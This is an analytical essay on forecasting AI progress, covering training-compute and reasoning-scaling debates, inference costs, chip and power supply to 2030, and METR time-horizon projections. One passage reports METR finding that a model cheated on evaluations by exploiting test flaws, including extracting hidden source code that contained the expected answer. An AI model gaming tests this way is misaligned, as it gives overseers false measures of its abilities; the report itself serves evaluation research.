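The largest known training runs hardly grew in 2025. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 4 used only about 9% more training compute than Grok 3, yet it scored almost 8 points higher. Epoch's fitted trend in training compute stayed at about 5x a year, but it goes back to 2020, so a pause in 2025 would barely change it.

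Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is uncertain. Ord reproduces a chart from xAI's launch video that suggests the company spent as much compute on RL as on pre-training. If so, and if Grok 4's pre-training used as much compute as all of Grok 3's training, the total would be about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost twice Epoch's figure.

The 6-point rate also warrants caution. Epoch's series of leading non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5, so nobody knows how quickly such models would have improved afterward. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fit a single trend to all models and found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Reasoning is probably the main cause, given how much it added to GPT-4o, but these dates are too imprecise to attribute the whole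 acceleration to it.

After the jump with o1, scores kept rising faster than they had before it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166, which is 23 points above o1. That gain took about 21 months, a rate of more than 13 points a year. If learning to reason had raised scores only once, the rate should have returned to about 6 points a year.

### Why Ord expected the gains to become expensive

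Ord's argument begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition for American high-school students. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take roughly 10,000 times the compute.

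Ord checked this against later models. Accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold across o1 and its successor, o3. He also found that o3, which had received about ten times as much RL as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to get the same results. This fits the same pattern, in which ten times the RL improves results about as much as three times the inference.

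RL still improved performance with little additional compute because developers had started with so little RL. The table shows how total training compute changes as RL compute grows and pre-training compute stays the same. Ord estimates that performance improves by the same amount with each row after the first.

| RL compute (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
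|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | — |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

In November 2025, Ord thought xAI had reached the third row and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which RL would become too expensive to scale further. Earlier research had suggested that increasing inference 1,000-fold helps about as much as increasing training 100-fold, which is roughly the step between one GPT generation and the next. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so a step of that size would take a millionfold increase in RL.

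That would leave inference as the main way to turn more compute into better results. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning on every question. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) tries to separate the two sources of improvement by comparing models that used different numbers of tokens. It attributes 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on three benchmarks to longer reasoning.

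Those percentages understate RL's contribution. RL made the longer reasoning useful, as Ord acknowledges, so a model without that training would have gained less from the same number of tokens. The split still shows that users have to pay for the extra tokens to get most of the benefit.

### What happened to prices

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the hardest new tasks are expensive at first, but argues that the cost soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of three in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of five a year. Epoch's very rough estimate of the general trend is a 5- to 10-fold fall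 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

Epoch also considers Ord's evidence on RL weak. It comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and better algorithms could change the result. In one small-scale study, a newer RL method improved with compute at more than twice the rate of an older one. If large models gained as much, RL would become about as efficient as inference in Ord's comparison. Epoch's objection that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis is weaker, because Ord found a version of the chart with relative values that confirm the 100-fold range.

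*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed price data. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market at the time. It then estimates how quickly the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost for the same score | 90% interval |
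|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The result for software is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. This gap matters because companies use reasoning models for long tasks most heavily in software. The results for science and maths support Epoch's reply. About 3x of the annual fall comes from better methods, and the rest from cheaper hardware and stronger competition between sellers.

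Gundlach and colleagues also found support for Ord. The cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because record scores came from larger models that reasoned for longer. These rates are imprecise because only five to seven models held the record on each benchmark.

The two findings are compatible, and together they show how quickly a user with a fixed budget can expect to benefit. Suppose that the best model costs ten times as much to run each year, and that the cost of any given ability then falls tenfold a year. The ability that the best model reaches in one year initially costs ten times the user's budget, and takes another year to become affordable. The user therefore progresses at half the speed of the leading models. In general:

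User's speed ÷ leading models' speed = log(annual fall) ÷ [log(annual fall) + log(annual rise)]

With a 10-fold fall and a 3-fold rise, the user progresses at 68% of the leading models' speed. With a 5-fold fall and an 18-fold rise, it is 36%. Gundlach's team measured something similar directly and found that, when the cost of running the benchmark was held constant, progress was about half as fast on GPQA-Diamond but only about 15% slower on AIME. The AIME result is a problem for Ord's argument because AIME provided much of his evidence. But this comparison holds spending constant rather than compute, and cheaper tokens let a user buy more reasoning for the same money.

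Some of the rise in cost also comes from giving models larger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this is different from spending more on the same job, and that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable increases in inference. A model should use more tokens to write a program that would take a person ten hours than one that would take ten minutes. If it uses 60 times as many, the cost per hour of human work saved is the same.

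Ord is right that the newest abilities have become more expensive to use, but Epoch AI has better evidence on how long they stay expensive. It is still unclear whether progress will slow. The ECI kept rising at about the same rate in the year after Ord's prediction, although he had allowed for another jump or two. Costs might not keep falling, either. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Epoch expects a shortage of compute to push up the price of the most capable models.

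### Forecasting without figures for training compute

Outsiders can't settle the dispute by comparing the training compute of the 2026 models with their scores, because no compute estimate appears to be public for any of the closed frontier ones. In May 2026, Epoch wrote that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. If the 5x trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any run did. Epoch's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 is therefore untested.

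Estimates had already become less reliable in 2025. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch inferred the compute of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from benchmark scores. Inferring compute from scores assumes that compute predicts ability, so a forecaster can't use such an estimate to test whether it does.

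Reasoning models make it particularly unsafe to assume a fixed relationship between training compute and ability. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4 with about ten times the training compute. If each further point had required the same proportional increase, GPT-5's score would imply about 12 times GPT-4.5's compute, or nearly 3 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Laws that regulate models by training compute have a related problem, since a developer can produce a more capable model with a smaller training run.

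Outsiders can still estimate a company's total computing capacity from its spending and electricity use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its compute spending was growing 4x a year. But a company divides its chips among research, training and serving users, so the total only sets an upper limit on the size of any one run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running all of them for nine months at a third of peak speed would provide about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, or 60 times GPT-4.5's training compute.

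A forecaster can instead extend the trend of 14 points a year without using compute, which would have worked well over the past two years. But the rate alone doesn't show how much of the progress came from larger training runs, RL, longer reasoning or better methods, so someone who expects chip supply to grow more slowly couldn't tell how far to lower the forecast.

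## Forecasting chip supply to 2030

A forecast of AI ability based on compute also needs a forecast of compute. The compute forecast should be easier, because factories, power stations and orders are visible years before the chips that depend on them are in use.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined whether physical limits would stop training compute from growing about 4x a year, the rate at the time. At that rate, the largest training run would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch concluded that such a run was likely feasible, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

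### The four limits

Epoch estimated how much of each input one developer could obtain by 2030, and the largest run this would allow.

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
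| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delay in moving data through the cluster | Time needed for each step of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, each needing about 1,700 watts with its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long:

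27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 GW

Few industrial sites use much more than 1 GW, but Epoch thought a campus of up to 5 GW was feasible by 2030, so a developer might have to spread a training run over several sites. For that case, Epoch projected 90 GW for all US data centres and subtracted 60 GW for work other than AI. If the largest developer held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 GW.

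To make an AI chip, a packaging plant has to join a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. In 2024, packaging and HBM were both scarcer than silicon. Two million H100s would have used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and Epoch projected that production of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year. The 2 × 10^29 run would need nearly 20 million H100 equivalents, a unit that expresses the capacity of other chips in H100s. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to total about 100 million.

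For data, Epoch started with the indexed web, which contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, so this much text would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. The rule of six operations per parameter per token then gives:

6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion ≈ 8 × 10^28 FLOP

That is less than half of what the run needs. Epoch expected the web to grow 50% by 2030, and thought images, video and audio could triple the available data. Text written by AI models might add much more.

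Delay is the loosest limit. Each training update must wait for data to pass through the whole model and back. Suppose a developer links data centres with an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run could complete about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, it could process about 10^16 tokens, enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

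Epoch's conclusion left little margin on power. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10^29 is the midpoint of the range for power across many sites, so a moderate shortfall would rule the run out. Epoch noted that growth on this scale would require developers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but it didn't model investment. In *AI in 2030*, a later report for Google DeepMind, Epoch again judged the bottlenecks it examined likely surmountable.

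Power has so far grown faster than the 2024 study projected. Epoch expected the power capacity of AI data centres to grow by about 47% a year, from 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023, which implies 6.5 GW two years later. In January 2026, The Decoder (2026) reported Epoch's estimate that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW. This probably covers the chips alone, because they were equivalent to over 15 million H100s, each rated at 700 watts. Epoch multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include cooling, networking and the rest of the building, which gives at least 25 GW. Even if only half of the chips were in the United States, American AI data centres would need about twice the projected power, although some chips may not yet have been connected.

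The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a site the size of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 GW, would grow to 5 GW in less than two years.

### Why installed capacity has grown faster than sales

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. It also estimates that growth in the capacity added each quarter slowed from roughly 6x a year in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024. The total is the sum of these additions over time, so the two grow at different rates whenever growth in the additions changes.

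Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that new capacity was 2.7 times as large as in 2024. If the stock ended 2025 at 15 million H100 equivalents, it began the year at 5 million, and new capacity was 10 million. New capacity in 2024 was therefore 3.7 million, which leaves 1.3 million at the end of 2023. The last two rows assume that new capacity keeps growing 2.5x a year and that nobody retires old chips.

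| Year | New capacity (millions) | Stock at year end (millions) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 | 5 | 3.9x |
| 2025 | 10 | 15 | 3.0x |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 62.5 | 102.5 | 2.6x |

The stock grew quickly in 2024 because new capacity was large compared with the few chips already installed. As the stock catches up, its growth falls towards 2.5x a year. This slowdown has probably started. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch, reports that plain computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year.

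If the stock keeps growing 3.3x a year from the end of 2025, it will grow 390-fold by the end of 2030. If new capacity grows 2.5x a year instead, the stock will grow 108-fold. The 3.3x rate is also based on incomplete data. Epoch's figures for Nvidia and Google go back to 2022, but those for other makers begin only in 2024, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. If the other makers account for a fifth of the stock, excluding them entirely would lower the rate to about 3.1x.

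Counting chips gives yet another growth rate. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing capacity doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

New capacity may be growing more slowly than 2.5x a year, but Epoch doesn't find the slowdown statistically significant. A lull between chip generations would look much like a lasting slowdown, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

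### The shortages of 2026

Demand for compute exceeded supply in the first half of 2026. In April, Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia told an industry conference that AI companies were running out of capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026). OpenAI had scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free up compute for its main services. Users of Anthropic's coding tool were reaching usage caps sooner than expected. The price of renting Nvidia chips had risen by about 48% in the preceding months. Galabov blamed shortages of power, grid connections, memory, other components and chipmaking capacity.

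These shortages occurred while supply was growing quickly. Forecasters can't tell from sales alone whether buyers or factories are limiting growth, so rental prices are useful extra evidence. When prices and sales both rise, buyers want more chips than factories and data centres can provide. When prices fall, the cause may be weak demand or cheaper production.

Analysts disagreed about which input would be scarcest. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel predicted that chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML would be the main constraint by 2030. He also expected a severe memory shortage, but thought the United States would have enough power. Less than two years earlier, Epoch had ranked power as the main constraint. By November, Patel's research firm, SemiAnalysis, had cut its forecast for chip spending for reasons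 mostly unrelated to these inputs.

### Cheaper chips or fewer chips?

SemiAnalysis published the cut on 13 November 2026, 11 days after its previous forecast. The revised figures come from *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) and *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). The earlier figures in the table are calculated from the percentage cuts.

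| Year | Previous forecast | Revised forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about $392 billion | $392 billion | almost none |
| 2027 | about $770 billion | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | about $1,050 billion | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | about $1,350 billion | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | about $1,540 billion | $923 billion | −40% |

Lower spending reduces compute only if buyers get fewer or weaker chips, rather than the same chips at lower prices. SemiAnalysis also forecasts the total area of silicon in AI chips, so we can roughly separate the two effects. Its new forecast for 2030 puts spending at 60% of the previous forecast and silicon area at 85%. Dividing 0.60 by 0.85 gives 0.71, so buyers would pay 29% less for the same area. On a logarithmic scale, lower prices account for about two-thirds of the cut in spending, and less silicon for one-third. The forecast for memory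 in 2030 falls by 12%, close to the 15% fall in silicon area.

Lower prices don't explain the cut in forecast spending for 2028, because forecast demand for memory that year falls by 30%, slightly more than spending does. Spending is cut by a larger percentage for 2030, but the loss of hardware may be larger in 2028.

According to 456X Semi-AI, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of power demand by a third, and chips that draw less electricity than it had expected account for 60% of the reduction in 2030. The loss of compute is close to 15% if those chips do the same work with less power, but could be closer to a third if they are slower. SemiAnalysis expects silicon area to grow 57% in 2029. At that rate, the cut would delay a given level of supply by 4 to 11 months.

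The effect also varies between companies. SemiAnalysis expects Broadcom to earn 11% less from custom AI chips over 2026 to 2030 because cheaper memory will lower their price, but to ship the same number, so compute doesn't fall. For Nvidia in 2030, SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of computing revenue by 66% and total power draw by 59%, which suggests a large fall in the amount of hardware.

SemiAnalysis's main reasons were slower revenue growth at leading AI companies in the third quarter and growing caution among lenders and investors. Projects without a contract from one of the largest cloud companies were affected most. SemiAnalysis gave less weight to the US midterm elections, which delayed 5.8 GW of data centres due to open between the second half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. Despite this forecast, it still expects AI companies to earn more than most analysts predict.

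### What FLOP/s leaves out

Most of the capacity figures so far are in peak operations per second. That measure is a reasonable starting point for estimating training capacity, but a poor guide to how many AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) a chip can run.

To write each token, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory and performs about two operations with each one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can perform 10^16 8-bit operations per second, and a system of 72 of them reads 576 terabytes per second, or 8 terabytes per chip. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte. A chip serving one user would therefore perform two operations for every byte it read, when it could perform 1,250:

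10^16 operations per second ÷ 8 × 10^12 bytes per second = 1,250 operations per byte

More than 99% of its arithmetic capacity would be idle. Operators avoid this by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every user.

This works less well for agents. An agent may have hundreds of thousands of tokens in its context, the text it has already read or written. The system stores intermediate results for each token in a cache to avoid repeating the work. Every task has its own cache, so each extra task uses more memory and adds more data to read. Long contexts can fill the HBM and force operators to move caches to slower memory, according to SemiAnalysis. Operators also have to transfer caches between machines and split large models across many chips, so the links between chips can limit the whole system.

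OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip designed for inference, performs 3.4 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, about a third as many as Blackwell Ultra, but reads memory almost twice as fast, at up to 15.4 terabytes per second. A count based on 8-bit operations would treat it as about a third of a Blackwell Ultra, although OpenAI claims that it beats Nvidia's GB300 system when users need quick responses.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch that combines operations per second with memory and communication between chips. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. Each request has 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones to process (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). On this index, a GB300 counts as eight of Nvidia's older H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit operations.

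The growth rate also depends on the measure. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x), while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6x. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73% of agent capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of peak compute.

The 4.6x figure comes from a model of how chips should perform. When Epoch tested a GB300 with the large model Kimi K3, the chip reached about half its predicted speed. If older chips fall equally short, the growth rate stays the same. But if every Blackwell chip reaches half its predicted speed and all other chips reach their full predicted speed, the 2026 total falls by about 37% and growth falls to roughly 2.9x, or slightly more if the 2025 total also included Blackwell chips. Testing older chips the same way would show how much of the gap between 4.6x and 2.6x is real.

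Agent capacity will probably grow more slowly from now on. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If a full year's additions also grow 3.3x, the stock will grow about 3.6x over the following year. That may be too high, because in Epoch's model Nvidia's next chip has only about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300, a much smaller gain than the eightfold increase from the H200 to the GB300.

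### How far ahead anyone can see

The table below extends the earlier stock calculation to 2030. All three rows start with 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and add 25 million in 2026. The middle row uses SemiAnalysis's revised spending figures and an assumed 49% annual increase in performance per dollar, the rate Epoch measured for 2023 to 2025.

| Assumption after 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
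|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity stays at the 2026 level | 65 million | 90 million | 140 million |
| SemiAnalysis's revised spending | 100 million | 207 million | 665 million |
| New capacity grows 2.5x a year | 103 million | 259 million | 1,626 million |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 1.6 at the end of 2027, 2.9 at the end of 2028 and 12 at the end of 2030. The figures in the middle row are probably somewhat low, because SemiAnalysis expects prices to fall faster than before.

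Past errors are also a reason for caution. At the end of 2023, a forecaster who extended that year's 6x growth would have expected annual additions to grow 36-fold by 2025. They grew about sixfold, at the annual rate of 2.5x that Epoch measured. Even specialists with detailed data on orders changed their estimate for the following year by 19% in 11 days. Forecasters can therefore predict supply with reasonable confidence about one year ahead, and to within a factor of two perhaps two years ahead. For 2030, they can give only an order of magnitude.

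Simple extrapolation can also produce chip totals that would be hard to pay for. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) reported that the number of AI chips was on pace to rise from 20 million to about 200 million by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis's revised forecast for 2026 to 2028 totals about $1.8 trillion. Even if all of that went on the extra 180 million chips, they could cost at most about $10,000 each on average. Epoch AI puts the price of AI chips in the tens of thousands of dollars.

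For the 2 × 10^29 run in Epoch's 2024 study, the number of chips looks like a weaker constraint than money. All three rows pass 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2029, enough for the run if one developer could obtain a fifth of them. But that developer would also have to pay for about 6 GW of computing for roughly 216 days, three times as long as Llama's training. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the interview, put the cost of renting compute at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt per year, which would bring the run to $36 billion to $46 billion. By late 2026, Anthropic's total compute spending was already close to that much per year, up from $433 million in 2023. A company whose spending kept growing several-fold a year could soon afford the run, but only if its customers and investors provided the money.

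Financing also affects the physical limits. Epoch's 2024 study estimated that gas and solar plants take up to two years to build, new transformers can take two years to arrive, and transmission lines take about ten. Chipmakers also have to order equipment well before they need it. Companies make these commitments only when they expect someone to pay for the output, so cautious lending in 2027 could leave too little power or packaging capacity in 2029, even if demand has recovered by then. A forecast that treats the physical limits as fixed and separate from financing will miss this delay.

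## What slower compute growth would do to AI time horizons

If lenders or builders hold back the supply of chips, a forecaster needs to know how much this would delay new abilities. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived that if a developer's research compute grows half as fast as before, its models' time horizons also grow half as fast, so each doubling takes twice as long.

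### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the model's probability of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% probability of success.

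According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because the people METR hires are new to each task. Someone who already knew the project might need less time. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. METR first gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

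### From compute growth to horizon growth

The first of the two equations in Whitfill's model says that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how developers improve their algorithms:

Rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute they use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with the number of researchers in place of E.

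If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. If efficiency grows faster than that, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the benefit of extra experiments, and its growth slows. The opposite happens if it grows more slowly.

Now let s be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. From the first equation, the horizon grows at s times the combined growth rates of C and A. If developers always split their compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, both grow at the same rate as the total, g, which gives:

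Growth rate of the horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a rate doubles the doubling time. Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth only if s is constant. Whitfill and his co-authors inferred that it is, because OpenAI's research compute and the horizons of its models had both grown at roughly constant rates up to 2025. The two rates were also nearly equal.

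The result depends on four assumptions:

- **Only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress.** Neither human nor AI researchers are scarce, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips.
- **Developers keep the same split between training and experiments.** If they moved compute from one to the other, the two would grow at different rates for a while.
- **Algorithmic progress adjusts quickly.** When compute growth changes, progress takes months rather than years to settle at its new rate.
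- **The past value of s continues to apply.** A longer horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute at every scale.

### The test on two model families

Models in one family use the same methods at different sizes, so A stays fixed while C varies. If s is constant, a plot of horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points that span about four orders of magnitude of compute.

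The regression gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but used a single slope for all of them. That slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). However, horizons levelled off among the largest models, falling below the fitted line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, leaving the largest ones with too little data for their size. Adjusting for this with the formula from the Chinchilla study raised the R² to 0.949.

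This support is only modest, because most of the horizons came from benchmark scores rather than METR's tasks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than usual. Neither family was built for long reasoning, which has since become a major source of progress. Whitfill's team did not consider the evidence decisive, because it came from only two families and the adjusted points still showed some sign of levelling off.

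A curve that allowed for the bend at the top fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, as a more flexible curve usually will. With this curve, a slowdown in compute growth was forecast to delay the one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two years without the bend.

### How long the delays could be

Whitfill's team projected OpenAI's future compute from the company's spending projection to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at their past rate. In this scenario, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

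A simpler case shows where the delays come from. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes 3.4 doublings:

- At one doubling every 7 months: 3.4 × 7 ≈ 24 months
- If growth halves: 3.4 × 14 ≈ 47 months

Once compute growth halves, each remaining doubling of the time horizon takes seven months longer. Time horizons are shorter at 80% reliability than at lower reliability, so models need more doublings before they can do a month's work that reliably. A slowdown in 2028 could therefore have little effect on when models can do week-long tasks but delay year-long tasks by many years.

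### Horizons have grown faster than compute

METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Its table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent time horizon estimates by up to a quarter. Correcting an error of that size at the end of a two-year series would lengthen the doubling time only from 89 days to about 93.

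| Doubling time | Horizon growth per year | From 16 hours to a work month | The same if growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 24 months | 47 months |
| 4 months | 8x | 14 months | 27 months |
| 89 days | 17x | 10 months | 20 months |

Under Whitfill's model, if compute and horizons still grew at equal rates, research compute would have had to grow 8x a year to double horizons every four months and 17x a year to double them every 89 days. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which would have doubled horizons every six months. On a logarithmic scale, that growth accounts for about two-thirds of the four-month trend and half of the 89-day trend. OpenAI's total includes chips that serve users, so research compute could have grown somewhat faster or slower.

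The rest probably came largely from training models to reason. This weakens the argument for a constant s, which relied on horizons having grown at a constant rate. Whitfill's rule could still hold with a new ratio between the two growth rates, but two years of unusually fast progress are a poor basis for estimating that ratio.

The faster trend also makes the 2033 date look too late. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours in METR's January table. Doubling every seven months would have brought the leading model to seven hours by March 2026, when METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. If horizons double every four months from then on, they will reach a work month around May 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only AI's ability to do longer tasks or to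 do tasks more reliably.

### Measurements above 16 hours

That calculation starts at the point where METR's measurements become unreliable. In May 2026, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so a handful of results can change the estimate substantially. The choice of tasks also affects estimates of shorter time horizons. GPT-5's estimate rose by more than half when METR changed the set.

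Cheating is another source of error. METR (2026) reported in June that its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

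METR returned to the problem in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented its evidence on the abilities most relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

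Records of real work give shorter horizons too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents still failed at most tasks in both groups, although months earlier METR had measured horizons of at least 16 hours.

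But agents improved quickly on these tasks. They did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could manage at a success rate of about one in four more than doubled in seven months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both findings can be true if agents are attempting harder work without becoming much more reliable. In that case, the forecasts for 80% reliability are too early even without a slowdown in compute, because they assume that horizons at both success rates grow at the same pace.

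### Could AI researchers make up for fewer chips?

The main objection to Whitfill's model is that it assumes AI systems won't speed up AI research. If AI systems can do this research, they can improve algorithms faster, and the improved systems can then do still more research. Progress might therefore speed up even while chip supply grew more slowly.

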